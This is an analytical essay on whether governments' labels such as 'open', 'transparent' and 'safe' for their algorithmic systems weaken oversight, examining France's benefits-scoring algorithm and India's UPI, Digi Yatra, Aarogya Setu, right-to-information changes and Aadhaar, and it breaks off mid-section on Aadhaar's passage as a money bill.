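# How governments' use of words such as "open", "transparent" and "safe" for their AI systems affects oversight by courts and legislatures

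## What the labels can mean and how to tell whether they weaken oversight

Governments use software to help decide who gets a benefit and whose file to inspect, and to recognise people on camera. An algorithmic public system is any software, with or without machine learning, that a public body uses to make, guide or target decisions about people. Officials tend to describe these systems with approving words such as open, transparent, safe, ethical, voluntary and unbiased. A virtue label is a word of this kind that a government applies to its own system.

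Courts, legislatures, auditors, data protection authorities and information commissions oversee the executive because they can demand answers from it. Critics of virtue labels such as "open" and "safe" suspect that these labels cause deflection, meaning that an overseer learns, asks or orders less than it otherwise would because of how officials described the system. These critics are sometimes right, but a label may also be accurate, or inaccurate without consequence, and a government's critics occasionally use it against the government.

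In January 2026 France's national family benefits agency promised "transparency and ethical guarantees" for the program that picks households for checks, in Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). It also put source code online for the first time, the human-readable instructions that let others check what a program does. The code was for a new model, but fifteen organisations were already challenging the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, over a 2024 decision made when an older model was in use. According to the claimants' own brief, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the agency was still defending secrecy in court five days after the publication and had not yet answered a request for the older model.

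### Three words with many senses

"Open" is the hardest of the words to define. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, identified 98 concepts of openness, from open access to open surgery, in 224,123 article abstracts. Some writers define openness by a thing's properties, others by what people can do with it, and others by the benefits they hope it will bring. In computing, the word also carries the good reputation of open source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share. Officials who call a system open may mean any of five things, and "transparent" and "safe" each have at least three senses.

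| Word | Sense | What an outsider gains if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Interfaces | Can connect another program to the system, without seeing inside it |
| Open | Standards | Can read the technical rules and build something compatible |
| Open | Source code | Can read how the program works, if it is the version in use |
| Open | Data | Can analyse the records and look for patterns in the results |
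| Open | Governance | Has a say in what the system is for and who answers for it |
| Transparent | Published | Can read a document |
| Transparent | Explained | Can understand the document |
| Transparent | Verifiable | Can check how a particular result came about |
| Safe | From breach | Can expect that intruders will not take the data |
| Safe | From error | Can expect that the system will not wrongly refuse or accuse people |
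| Safe | From abuse | Can expect that operators and officials will not misuse it |

A system can easily be open in one sense but not in another. In *Digital Public Infrastructure*, Deshmukh and Diepeveen (2025) examine the shared, state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange known by that name. They argue that people confuse open source, open standards and open interfaces, and so call systems open even when outsiders can barely scrutinise them. In one case, the code a government released for a contact-tracing app was not the code of the app on people's phones.

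Machine learning makes this harder because much of a trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which no one can read as they would read code. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reviews the Model Openness Framework, a 2024 classification scheme that lists 17 components a developer could release or hold back. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that even the influential definition from the Open Source Initiative, which approves software licences, asks only for "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data. An overseer who suspects bias may need the data itself. Releasing components doesn't guarantee the benefits of openness either. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) gives the example of a model that anyone may legally modify but that few people have the computing power to modify.

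For "transparent", the most important distinction is between publishing something and letting people check it. Moore, in *Towards a Sociology of Institutional Transparency*, complains that open government programmes prize visibility over intelligibility. Heimstaedt and Dobusch (2018), in *Politics of Disclosure*, define transparency as systematic disclosure that meets the information needs of others. That seems the more useful standard here, since it depends on who needs the information. A clear explanation can still be wrong about how the program treated one household. Only verifiability, the ability of an outsider such as a judge or the person affected to check how the program reached its result, would reveal the error.

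Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and institutions, and the Indian identity system Aadhaar illustrates why. Its fingerprints are stored in a secure central database, according to *A Governance Framework for Digital Public Infrastructure*, a 2023 brief by Aaditeshwar Seth and colleagues for the T20, the G20's think-tank network. Yet errors in reading smudged prints have stopped elderly people and labourers from claiming food rations, and operators have abused the fingerprint machines to defraud customers. An official who calls the database safe because nobody has broken into it may be right about breaches, but that claim doesn't cover the errors or the abuse.

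### What each overseer can demand

Courts have the strongest powers but usually act last, because they must wait for someone to sue. A judge can order a public body to produce documents, sometimes for the judge alone to see, and can strike down a decision or a whole system. Courts often judge a decision as of a particular date, so they need verifiability for the exact version of the system that produced the result. The Conseil d'État has more latitude because, as La Quadrature du Net sets out, it can annul a regulation that was unlawful from the start or, failing that, repeal one that later events have made unlawful.

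Legislatures can question ministers, summon officials, refuse funding and rewrite the law. They need explanation and open governance, which means knowing what a system is for, how often it errs and who answers for it. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the French deputy Forteza pressed the health minister on whether the benefits agency was obeying a 2016 law that requires administrations to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. Written questions are limited because the government under scrutiny provides the answers. Independent evidence helps, and a volunteer observatory of public algorithms has provided some at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, where its members called transparency necessary but not sufficient.

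Auditors need access to internal records more than they need governments to publish information. They can inspect those records without waiting for a lawsuit or a publication, but they can usually only report what they find. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by the Dutch national audit office that only 5% of the AI systems reported by public bodies appeared in the public register, which nobody could have learned from the register alone.

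Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal data, so all three senses of "safe" concern them. In the European Union they can demand access to data and premises and can ban a use of data. European and UK law also require special safeguards for automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects that are made without meaningful human involvement. The phrase "a human decides" therefore has legal consequences, because the safeguards don't apply if it is true. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited when human involvement removes the safeguards. It ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the result.

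Information commissions hear appeals under right to information laws, which let the public demand documents from public bodies. India has a central commission and one in each state. Commissions mostly need "open" in its plainest sense, access to the document or code itself, and they can't do much about a document that doesn't exist. The United States has no commission with binding powers, so people whose requests are refused go to court. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the agency that runs Medicare for records of a programme in several states that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care (EFF, 2026).

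### How a word could deflect an overseer

The oldest relevant theory comes from the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson, who pointed out in 1938 that some familiar words have a vague descriptive meaning and a strong emotional charge. In what he called a persuasive definition, a speaker changes the word's descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional charge. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an online entry from a French research laboratory, describes his example. One person finds a friend lacking in culture because he is poorly educated and makes few literary references. The other answers that the friend's imagination and originality show a deeper culture, and so claims the word's prestige for him. A ministry does something similar if it calls a system open because of its interfaces, while its listeners approve because they take "open" to mean that the code is published.

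Stevenson allowed that speakers may do this "consciously or unconsciously", so deflection need not be deliberate. The entry also includes a good objection to him, that the first speaker was using a definition too, a traditional one that Stevenson simply took as the true one. Engineers have long talked of open interfaces, and an official who uses the word in their sense isn't being dishonest. For oversight, it matters whether the judge or deputy understood the word in a different sense and acted on it.

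There is better evidence that reassuring signs affect judges, but it comes from employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to vague civil rights laws by setting up policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They made this inference most often when plaintiffs had little clout and when the law required them to rule on something unobservable.

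In a follow-up, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining them. The effect was larger in the opinions of liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour plaintiffs, so sympathy for the weaker party is not much protection. They suggest that a grievance procedure makes an employer seem fair and rational, and that a busy judge doesn't stop to correct the impression. The result is a correlation in written opinions, though, and a judge who has already decided for the employer might mention the grievance procedure as a convenient reason. Neither study tested whether the effect extends to algorithms, although an ethics committee or a charter looks like the same kind of structure, and the workings of an unpublished risk score (a number computed for a person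 or household to decide who is investigated) are about as hard to observe as an employer's motives.

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argues that disclosure itself can be the problem. In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021), she coined "transparency-washing" for a focus on transparency that draws attention away from questions about power and about what an organisation actually does. Her examples were IBM, Google and Facebook. In a later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, she extended the criticism to states, regulators and courts. She argues that judges who review government surveillance examine how strict the procedures are and avoid asking whether the practice is necessary or proportionate. On this view, a court could order the release of all of a program's code and still be distracted from asking whether the program should exist. The argument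 is serious, but without limits it would make every disclosure suspect, so it needs some evidence that the court could have asked the larger question and failed to pursue it.

A related term in wider use is openwashing, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* defines as marketing a system as open to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers while withholding what they would need to scrutinise it. Most writing on openwashing is about companies' AI models, but McKinney, Montiel and Brandusescu (2018), in *Open Washing*, apply the term to governments, including those that through negligence never secured the right to publish important data. Paris and colleagues warn that real cases are hard to identify without an agreed meaning of "open". Partial openness can also be worth having. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who use open models, reports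 that users knew the training data was missing and still found the models useful.

Ethics-washing is the use of ethical language or advisory boards to look responsible and avoid binding rules. The term also developed in discussions of technology companies. *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025) gives the closest account for governments. It describes laws and policies that formally put people at the centre but don't follow through. One example is a rule that a person must oversee an AI system, under which that person ends up rubber-stamping results they have no means of evaluating.

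### When the state is the speaker

Theories about companies and employers need adjusting before they apply to governments. Customers who distrust a company can often leave, but people often can't get essential services without using the state's system. A company that misdescribes its product also risks a deceptive advertising case, whereas consumer agencies don't police ministers' press releases. Courts in many countries presume that officials have acted properly, and private defendants can't count on that presumption to the same degree.

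Other differences make governments easier to oversee than companies. Parliaments can call ministers back, and freedom of information laws apply far more to public bodies than to private ones. The minister who launches a system, the agency that runs it and the lawyer who defends it may also describe it differently, and only some of them speak in settings where a false statement has consequences. Companies mostly want sales, whereas government bodies may want to avoid sharing information. *The Politics of Open Government Data* treats government data as a strategic resource that organisations are unlikely to share, and describes responses to pressure for openness that range from conformity to active resistance. A body inclined to resist could use a word like "open" to deflect scrutiny, which is a reason to look for deflection but doesn't prove it.

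### Four questions for every case

A label and weak oversight often turn up together without one causing the other. Four questions help to tell the situations apart.

1. What was claimed, and to whom? A slogan at a launch, a reply to a deputy and a sworn statement to a court are different acts, and an overseer may never have heard the slogan.
2. How did the claim compare with the facts? This means fixing the sense of the word, the version of the system and the date. "The code is public" can be true of this year's model and false of the one that cut off someone's benefit.
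3. Was it offered to an overseer, or did it stand in for an answer? An agency that calls its system transparent and attaches the code has made a claim that others can test. An agency that receives a request for the code and replies that the system is transparent has used the word instead of answering.
4. Did the overseer then learn, ask or order less? The best evidence is a judgment or report that gives the label as a reason for not looking further. It is weaker evidence if the questions merely stopped after the reassurance, and weaker still if all one can show is that the overseer did little.

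A label counts as deflection only if the answer to the last question is yes and the label contributed to that outcome. A false claim is dishonest even if every judge ignored it, but in that case it did not deflect oversight.

### Other reasons why overseers learn little

The most common alternative explanation for weak oversight is statutory secrecy. If a law exempts a document, or doesn't cover the body that holds it, praise for the system makes no difference. *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration's argument that DOGE is exempt* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports on a case that is only about coverage. The justices will consider whether the US Department of Government Efficiency is an agency under the public-records law or a presidential advisory body outside it. To tell whether a label weakened oversight, researchers can check what ground officials gave for refusing and whether it would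 have held up without the label.

Contracts can have the same effect. McKinney and colleagues describe governments that can't publish data because they never obtained the rights from a supplier. They also describe gaps in coverage. For example, Canada's open government directive doesn't cover postcode data, the country's most requested dataset, because the post office is a state-owned enterprise. In these cases the failure dates from the signing of the contract or the drafting of the directive, often years before a minister used the word "open".

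Judges also defer to the executive on security and technical matters when no one has used a virtue label. Showing that the label caused the deference would require evidence that the same court probed harder in a similar case without it, and that comparison is rarely available. Oversight may also be weak because officials or those who oversee them lack skill. Mark and Morison report that the OECD attributes thin disclosure to institutional incapacity, political reluctance, and fears about cybersecurity and intellectual property. McKinney and colleagues add that officials with good intentions and few resources are not openwashing, though a minister may later oversell their work. These explanations can combine with deflection. For example, a court with no one who can read code may be more likely to accept an assurance instead of examining the code.

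A public claim can also help an agency's critics. Once an agency has called its system transparent, a refusal to disclose becomes harder to defend, and critics can use whatever it does publish. In La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the French claimants welcomed the new code but insisted that "transparency alone is not enough". Within weeks they were citing its variables to the Conseil d'État as evidence of discrimination. A claim that source code is online is more useful to critics than a promise to be ethical, because anyone can check the first within minutes, while the second gives them very little to hold the agency to.

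## India's open digital systems: payments, airport face recognition and the Covid app

India's government presents its shared digital systems to other countries as a model, and openness is a large part of the appeal. *India's Digital Public Infrastructure*, published by the government's Press Information Bureau in March 2026, names "scale, openness and integration" as what distinguishes the Indian approach. India's systems are the usual example of digital public infrastructure (DPI), a term that spread after India chaired the G20 in 2023. The G20's definition, reproduced in *DPI*, a post by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, makes openness optional, since it says that such systems "should be secure and interoperable" but only that they "can be built on open standards".

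### What is open about the India Stack

The Indian systems developed around Aadhaar, a biometric identity number that the state began issuing in 2010. In May 2015 the government told its agencies to publish open application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify the requests one program can send to another and the replies it can expect. *The State and Software Capital* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that iSPIRT, a think tank of Indian software entrepreneurs, rebranded these interfaces as "India Stack" and promoted them to start-ups.

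Promoters usually describe four layers, which the lawyer Smriti Parsheera sets out in a 2024 article for CASI, a centre for Indian studies at the University of Pennsylvania. Someone applying for a small loan by phone might use all four within minutes. The "presence-less" layer, Aadhaar, lets the lender confirm who the applicant is without a meeting. The "paper-less" layer includes DigiLocker, a document wallet with 676 million users, which supplies verified copies of certificates. The "consent" layer lets the applicant authorise a bank to send the lender account records. The "cash-less" layer, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), moves the money between accounts at different banks in real time.

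Firms can build on these systems without asking the state to write software for them. People benefit because a customer of one bank can use Google's payment app to pay someone who uses a rival app and a different bank. The UPI interface shows developers how to request a payment and read the reply, but not how the system flags a suspicious transaction or what happens to the records afterwards.

The Press Information Bureau's text is fairly consistent in how it uses "open". It describes the stack as "built on open APIs" and cites API Setu, a government platform that hosts 8,036 interfaces from 2,559 publishers. It also calls an online shopping network open because buyers and sellers can use different apps. It applies the term "open source" only to CoWIN, the vaccination platform that India offered to the world for free, and MOSIP, an identity platform that more than 25 countries are adopting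 or exploring. Both appear in the part about helping other countries. India's own identity system, Aadhaar, runs on different software.

The finance minister went further in the 2023–24 budget speech, promising that digital infrastructure for agriculture would be an "open source, open standard and interoperable public good" (Prakash 2024, *Data Governance Framework*). A 2014 policy tells government bodies to use open source software unless they document a reason not to, and a 2015 policy tells them to publish the source code of new software. Prakash notes that courts cannot enforce either policy because they are not laws, and that the 2015 one has had little effect. According to SFLC.in, all the layers of the stack remain largely closed source, and people confuse using open source tools to build a system with making the system itself open source.

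A court or legislature that wanted to hold the government to its claims of openness would struggle to find an authoritative statement of them. IT for Change's *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025) found no official policy document that explains the whole programme. The closest was a 2024 task force report that listed openness among its design principles. Prakash reports that the lack of any benchmark for openness is one reason critics accuse the India Stack of openwashing. It also makes the accusation hard to settle, since the government could reply that it only ever meant that the interfaces were open.

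### Private companies with a public purpose

Government bodies own and run Aadhaar, DigiLocker and Aarogya Setu, the Covid contact-tracing app. UPI and the airport face recognition system belong to separate non-profit companies. A well-known 2011 report by the Technology Advisory Group for Unique Projects, a government advisory body, set out the idea behind that arrangement. It proposed placing public digital systems in "private companies with a public purpose", which it called national information utilities. The group's chair was Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of the software company Infosys, who was then running Aadhaar.

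The group's reasons were practical. Parsheera explains that a company can decide faster than a ministry and has more freedom in hiring and buying. A non-profit company must also reinvest its surplus, so its shareholders have less incentive to exploit a captive public. The group recognised that such utilities tend to become natural monopolies and saw a role for competing utilities.

India has some competition between apps that use UPI but almost none between operators of such payment systems. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which owns UPI, is the only body that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has authorised as an umbrella operator for retail payments. The Reserve Bank invited applications from rivals in 2019 but had approved none five years later, saying that none was innovative enough.

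Banks set up NPCI in 2008, before the 2011 report, under plans that Parliament had discussed when it passed the payments law of 2007. NPCI's *PFMI Disclosure Report March 2023* (2023) describes the company as an initiative of the Reserve Bank and the Indian Banks' Association. The Reserve Bank owns no shares in NPCI, although Phenomenal World counts it among the owners. Banks and payment companies hold the shares, and state-owned banks have always had the majority, with 57% in 2019 according to The Quint's *NPCI A Public Body?*.

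### Does NPCI have to answer requests for information?

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 covers "public authorities", which include bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances, directly or indirectly. A citizen who wants to know how UPI handles fraud therefore needs to show that NPCI meets one of those tests.

The Central Information Commission considered whether NPCI was a public authority in *Neeraj Sharma v. NPCI*. It held seven hearings, then called a surprise eighth in November 2019 and asked again whether UPI was a monopoly. NPCI's managing director denied that it was. The commission then ruled that NPCI was not a public authority because the government lacked "pervasive control" over it. The government held no shares, appointed no directors and didn't run the company day to day. The commission treated the state-owned banks as separate from the government.

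The lawyer Prashant Reddy T. and the law student Yogesh Byadwal dispute this reasoning in The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (2026). They point out that NPCI counts as a government company because state-owned banks hold most of its shares, and that India's national auditor appoints its auditor for that reason. They also cite the 87.3 billion rupees that the government set aside between 2021 and 2025 to support firms that processed card and UPI payments for which merchants paid no fee. NPCI has gone further than the commission, arguing in the Madras High Court that it isn't part of the "state". If the court agrees, citizens can't enforce their fundamental rights against NPCI in the ordinary way.

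The argument that NPCI is a public authority under the Right to Information Act seems stronger on funding than on control. In 2013 the Supreme Court held, in a case about cooperative banks in Kerala, that regulation and supervision don't amount to control, which has to be substantial. Company law also ordinarily treats a company as distinct from its shareholders. The subsidies are harder to dismiss because the act covers indirect finance, though much of the money went to banks and apps rather than NPCI itself.

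NPCI's status under the Right to Information Act may change. On 1 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled that the act covers India's largest stock exchange, which is also a company (Thapliyal, 2026, *National Stocks Exchange Is 'Public Authority' Under Right To Information Act*). By the end of that month the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the exchange's appeal and had suspended the information commission's order against it (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Stays CIC Order Holding NSE Amenable To RTI Act*). The case isn't about NPCI, but a ruling on what makes a company a public authority would probably affect it.

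### Digi Yatra

Digi Yatra lets passengers pass through airport checks by showing their faces to a camera. The aviation ministry announced the policy in October 2018, and the Digi Yatra Foundation was formed in February 2019. The government's Airports Authority of India owns 26% of the foundation, and five airport companies own the rest in equal shares. Reddy and Byadwal note that the home ministry had to waive a security rule before airports could use the software in place of an identity check by the security force.

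In February 2024 K.C. Venugopal, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether Digi Yatra, the airport face recognition system, came under the right to information law and, if not, how the government protected passengers' privacy. In the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra Central Ecosystem* (2024), the junior minister V.K. Singh replied that the Digi Yatra Foundation was a not-for-profit company under the Companies Act "and hence" fell outside the law. He also gave assurances about safety, saying that passengers' details stay on their own phones, that the departure airport receives them in encrypted form, and that the system deletes them 24 hours after the flight leaves. He added that agencies approved by the national cybersecurity body audit the process.

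The "hence" doesn't follow, because the act's criteria are ownership, control and finance, and non-profit status doesn't determine any of them. The minister could have argued that a 26% public stake is too small to count as ownership. That might have been a good argument, but he didn't make it, and he cited no ruling by a court or commission.

The answer also left the assurances hard to check. An audit report would show whether the system deletes the data on time, but if the foundation is outside the law, a passenger can't demand the report from it. The passenger could instead ask the ministry or the Airports Authority, which are both covered, for any copies they hold. *RTI to Ministry of Civil Aviation on DigiYatra Foundation*, a request by Anushka Jain, a lawyer with the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, asked both the ministry and the DigiYatra Foundation for tenders, bids,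 minutes and any legal opinion on setting up the company. She received a response, so such requests can get an answer, but they cover only the papers that a public body holds.

### The Covid app

The government launched Aarogya Setu on 2 April 2020, a week into a national lockdown. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that officials could trace the contacts of infected people. Parliament passed no law for it. Officials described it as voluntary, but on 1 May the home ministry used its disaster management powers to require every public and private employee to install it. Two weeks later the ministry relaxed this, asking employers only to make a "best effort". On 11 May a government committee issued a protocol that set out how agencies could use and share the data, and that would expire after six months.

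Critics asked to see the code, and on 26 May the government announced that the app was now open source. It published the code of the Android version and offered rewards to people who found flaws. Few governments had done as much at the time, but the code for the server, which stored the uploaded data and worked out who was at risk, stayed private until November.

A more basic problem is that the code the government did publish may not have matched the app on people's phones. Outsiders can check this only if they can build the app from the published code and get the same result. Deshmukh and Diepeveen complained of a mismatch between released and running code in a contact-tracing app they didn't name, which was probably Aarogya Setu. If so, a reader of the code could learn roughly how the app was meant to work but couldn't confirm what it did with anyone's data.

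Another dispute was about who had made the Covid app. In August 2020 the journalist Saurav Das used the right to information law to ask how the app was created and which companies and officials were involved, and to request the related files. The National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, replied that it didn't hold the information, although the app's own website credited it with the design. Other offices passed the request around. In late October the Central Information Commission refused to accept that there were no records of how an app of this size was made. It ordered officials to explain why it shouldn't fine them.

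The government responded publicly within a day or two, saying that the agency had built the app with volunteers from industry and universities, and that it had published the contributors' names when it released the code in May. The commission closed the penalty proceedings in November without fining anyone, and Das challenged that outcome in the Delhi High Court.

Meanwhile a software engineer, Anivar Aravind, had sued in the Karnataka High Court. In October 2020 the court said that, without a law behind the app, public bodies couldn't deny anyone a service for not installing it. On 25 January 2021 it made an interim order that stopped the central government and the National Informatics Centre from sharing users' health data without their informed consent. The judges didn't need the source code to reach this decision. They compared the privacy policy that users had accepted with the May protocol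 and found, on a preliminary view, that users had never agreed to the sharing that the protocol allowed.

The app remained in use after the emergency, and the Press Information Bureau now describes it as a "National Health App" through which people can register for a health account, see laboratory reports and book online consultations. The bureau's 2026 account covers the app's launch and new functions but not its code, the information commission or the court.

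### How a privacy law narrowed the right to information

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, rewrote section 8(1)(j) of the right to information law. Under the old version, officials could refuse personal information if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if disclosure would invade someone's privacy without good reason. Even then, they had to release it if the larger public interest justified disclosure. The clause also barred officials from denying citizens anything they couldn't deny to Parliament. The new version, which Prakash compares with the old, removes any duty to give a citizen "information which relates to personal information".

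The change took effect in mid-November 2025, when the government issued the rules under the act and brought some provisions into force. Most of the duties on organisations that hold personal data were set to take effect 18 months later. Officials thus gained wider grounds to refuse requests well before citizens gained most of the privacy rights the act was supposed to create.

Another clause, section 8(2), still lets an official release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm, and the government relies on it in defending the change. A contributor to the news site Article 14 therefore overstated the result by calling it a "blanket ban" on access to personal information about others. But section 8(2) says only that the official "may" release the information, and an official who is unsure has little reason to take the risk. Investigators often need names, and officials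 could now refuse, on privacy grounds alone, a request like Das's for the people behind an app or a request for a list of households that a program struck off a benefit.

*Indians demand more info than ever* (Mohan, 2026) reports a record number of information requests in 2024–25, fewer replies, and ministries that cite personal data and national security when they refuse. Hindustan Times' *HT interview* (2026) recalls that amendments in 2019 had already given the central government control over information commissioners' tenure and pay. In the interview, the activist Nikhil Dey, whose organisation campaigned for the original right-to-information law, contrasts the openness that the law assured with the logins that digitisation brought.

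The Reporters' Collective (2026), a group of investigative journalists, announced in February 2026 that it had asked the Supreme Court to intervene against the change. It accuses the government of deliberately setting the right to privacy against the right to information. The constitution protects both rights, so the court will have to weigh them, and the old balancing clause may not have been the only lawful way to do so.

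### Trust and safety in the AI guidelines

The IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, about a week before the change to the information law took effect. The first of their seven principles is that trust is the foundation, and the last covers safety, resilience and sustainability. Another favours responsible innovation over cautious restraint, other things being equal. The ministry saw no need for a separate AI law at that point and proposed to rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments by industry and new coordinating bodies.

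The guidelines create no legal duties, so a person wronged by a government AI system can't sue on the ground that it fell short of them, and would need to rely on a right in some other law. The 2023 act offers less help than its European equivalent. Prakash points out that the Indian act contains no right to avoid solely automated decisions. Its rights of access, correction and erasure apply only to data that people have provided by consent or voluntarily, so a government body that relies on another legal ground generally needn't respond to requests made under them. The government also directly controls the board that enforces the act.

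This matters more because the guidelines recommend building AI into India's digital infrastructure, as SFLC.in notes. If an agency adds a trained model to a system whose ordinary code is already unpublished, outsiders will find its results even harder to check. The guidelines may prove harmless, or even useful as a standard that critics can quote. So far there is no sign that a court or committee has accepted them in place of a rule.

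### The government's case

In January 2026 UPI connected 691 banks and processed 21.7 billion transactions worth about 28 trillion rupees. It carries 81% of India's retail payments by volume. The number of basic bank accounts under a national programme rose from 147 million in 2015 to 577 million in March 2026. The Press Information Bureau credits open interfaces with much of this because they let banks, start-ups and public agencies connect to the same systems.

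Open standards also help the state, because a ministry that adopts a royalty-free standard can change suppliers without rebuilding its systems. India has had a policy of preferring such standards since 2010. Users benefit too, since they can switch payment apps without changing banks. For these purposes the interfaces should be open, and publishing UPI's internal code would add little. Publishing it might also help fraudsters, which is a reasonable ground for keeping some of it private.

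The claim that UPI is low-cost needs qualifying. Merchants long paid nothing for it because the government covered part of the cost, a subsidy the Reserve Bank's governor acknowledged. In September 2026 the government introduced a 0.4% fee on payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees, and a lawyer challenged it within days, according to Hindustan Times' *Plea in SC challenges 0.4% fee on payments of above ₹2,000* (2026).

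The claim about competition is also only partly true. Deshmukh and Diepeveen report that multinational companies control about 85% of the app layer of one payment system built on open protocols, while the public app has far fewer users. NPCI set a limit on the market share of any one UPI app but has postponed enforcing it several times.

The fee dispute shows that NPCI is still subject to the courts. In late September the Supreme Court declined to suspend the charge, but one of the judges asked whether it was a tax or a fee and, if neither, what legal basis it had, according to Business Standard's *Supreme Court refuses interim stay on UPI MDR, seeks Centre's response* (2026). By November NPCI was defending the charge in court and explaining that merchants couldn't pass it on to customers, according to The New Indian Express' *NPCI defends UPI MDR in SC* (2026). A lawsuit over a specific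 charge can therefore get answers from the company that an information request might not.

### Did the labels weaken oversight?

When the government calls the India Stack as a whole open, it is mostly addressing the public and foreign governments. The claim is accurate if it refers to interfaces but not if it refers to source code. The government promised Parliament open source infrastructure for agriculture in the budget, and members can hold the minister to that promise. No Indian court or commission appears to have cited the word "open" as a reason for less scrutiny, so the evidence doesn't show that the word deflected oversight here. Prakash's sources may be right about openwashing, but their charge is that the public was misled, which can be true even if no overseer was.

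NPCI's exemption has a different cause. The commission decided the case on shareholding, board appointments and day-to-day control, and its reasoning would have led to the same result if nobody had ever called UPI open or public. However, when members of Parliament debating the payments law asked who would own the new company, the finance minister, P. Chidambaram, had assured them it would be "a public sector corporation owned by the public sector banks". The 2019 decision held that ownership by those banks was irrelevant.

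Members of Parliament could reasonably have assumed that a public sector corporation would answer to the public. But the government did write the ownership requirement into the law, so the members got what they had asked for. Calling this deflection would require evidence that they would also have insisted on coverage by the information law if the minister had described the company differently. The India Forum article argues more broadly that these bodies call themselves a "public good" when they want money or influence and deny being public when asked to account for themselves. NPCI does fit this pattern, which is a good argument for Parliament to settle the status of such companies by statute, but it doesn't show that the word "public" caused the commission's ruling.

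Digi Yatra comes closest to meeting the test. In a formal answer to Venugopal, a member of Parliament, the minister described the foundation as "not-for-profit" instead of giving the legal analysis that the question called for. His assurances about encryption and deletion were a fair reply to the question about privacy, but outsiders could not verify them from the answer. There is no proof, however, that the wording affected oversight. Venugopal may have been unconvinced but had no convenient way to press further, and a commission or court applying the proper legal test might find that the foundation is outside the law anyway.

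The government's claim that Aarogya Setu was open source was partly false when it was made, because the server code was missing and the published code apparently wasn't that of the running app. Five months later, the government cited the code release in its public reply to a question about who had commissioned and built the app. Published code doesn't show this, although a list of contributors gives part of the answer. The Central Information Commission had already refused to accept officials' answer that they didn't hold the information. It later decided not to penalise them, perhaps because of the government's explanation or because it was reluctant to impose fines. The Karnataka High Court ignored the claim of openness and asked what users had consented to.

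"Privacy" is also a word of approval, and the government used it in changing the information law. The word didn't stop opposition members from raising the campaigners' objections during the 2023 debate, but they lost the vote, and Prakash reports that the government didn't address any of the objections.

The same ministry had earlier refused to release the comments from a public consultation on a previous data protection bill. The information commission called that refusal "grossly improper", according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *CIC observes that IT Ministry's denial on RTI for comments*. In 2021 the commission told the ministry to reconsider and to release the comments unless it could identify a valid exemption. Officials handling such requests now have wider legal exemptions than they did then.

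## India's Aadhaar identity system: claims of safety and the 2018 Supreme Court judgment

Indian judges gave more weight to claims of safety than to claims of openness. In March 2018 the head of the agency that runs Aadhaar gave five Supreme Court judges a slide presentation about the system's security. Six months later a majority of them upheld most of the scheme, citing the presentation as one of their reasons.

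The government set up the agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), in 2009. It had issued more than 1.29 billion Aadhaar numbers by March 2021, according to *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor.

### How Aadhaar identifies people

At an enrolment centre, an operator who often works for a private contractor records the applicant's name, date of birth, gender and address. The operator also takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. The authority's software encrypts the record and sends it to a central database. Computers there compare the new fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled, a step known as de-duplication. If they find no match, the authority issues a 12-digit number.

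To collect subsidised grain, a person gives this number at the ration shop and puts a finger on a scanner. The central computers compare the print with the one on file for that number and return a yes or a no. Some organisations check a code sent by text message instead of a fingerprint, and some can also receive the person's name and address if the person consents.

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the software scores their similarity and accepts any pair above a set threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more genuine people. Worn fingerprints make a failure more likely, and a weak internet connection can prevent anyone from being verified. De-duplication is harder because the software compares each newcomer with more than a billion people. It can wrongly reject someone new or miss someone who has enrolled before.

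People can also misuse the system. An enrolment operator could keep copies of documents, a shopkeeper could pretend that a scan had failed and sell the grain, and an official with access to the logs could see which organisations had checked someone's identity and when.

### Passing the law as a money bill

Aadhaar had no statute of its own until 2016. A parliamentary committee had rejected an earlier bill in 2011. Most Indian laws need the agreement of both houses of Parliament, but the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, can only recommend changes to a money bill, within 14 days, and the lower house can ignore them. Article 110 of the constitution defines a money bill as one that contains only provisions on taxation, government borrowing, spending from the main public account (the Consolidated Fund) and matters incidental to these. The Speaker of the lower house certifies that a bill qualifies.

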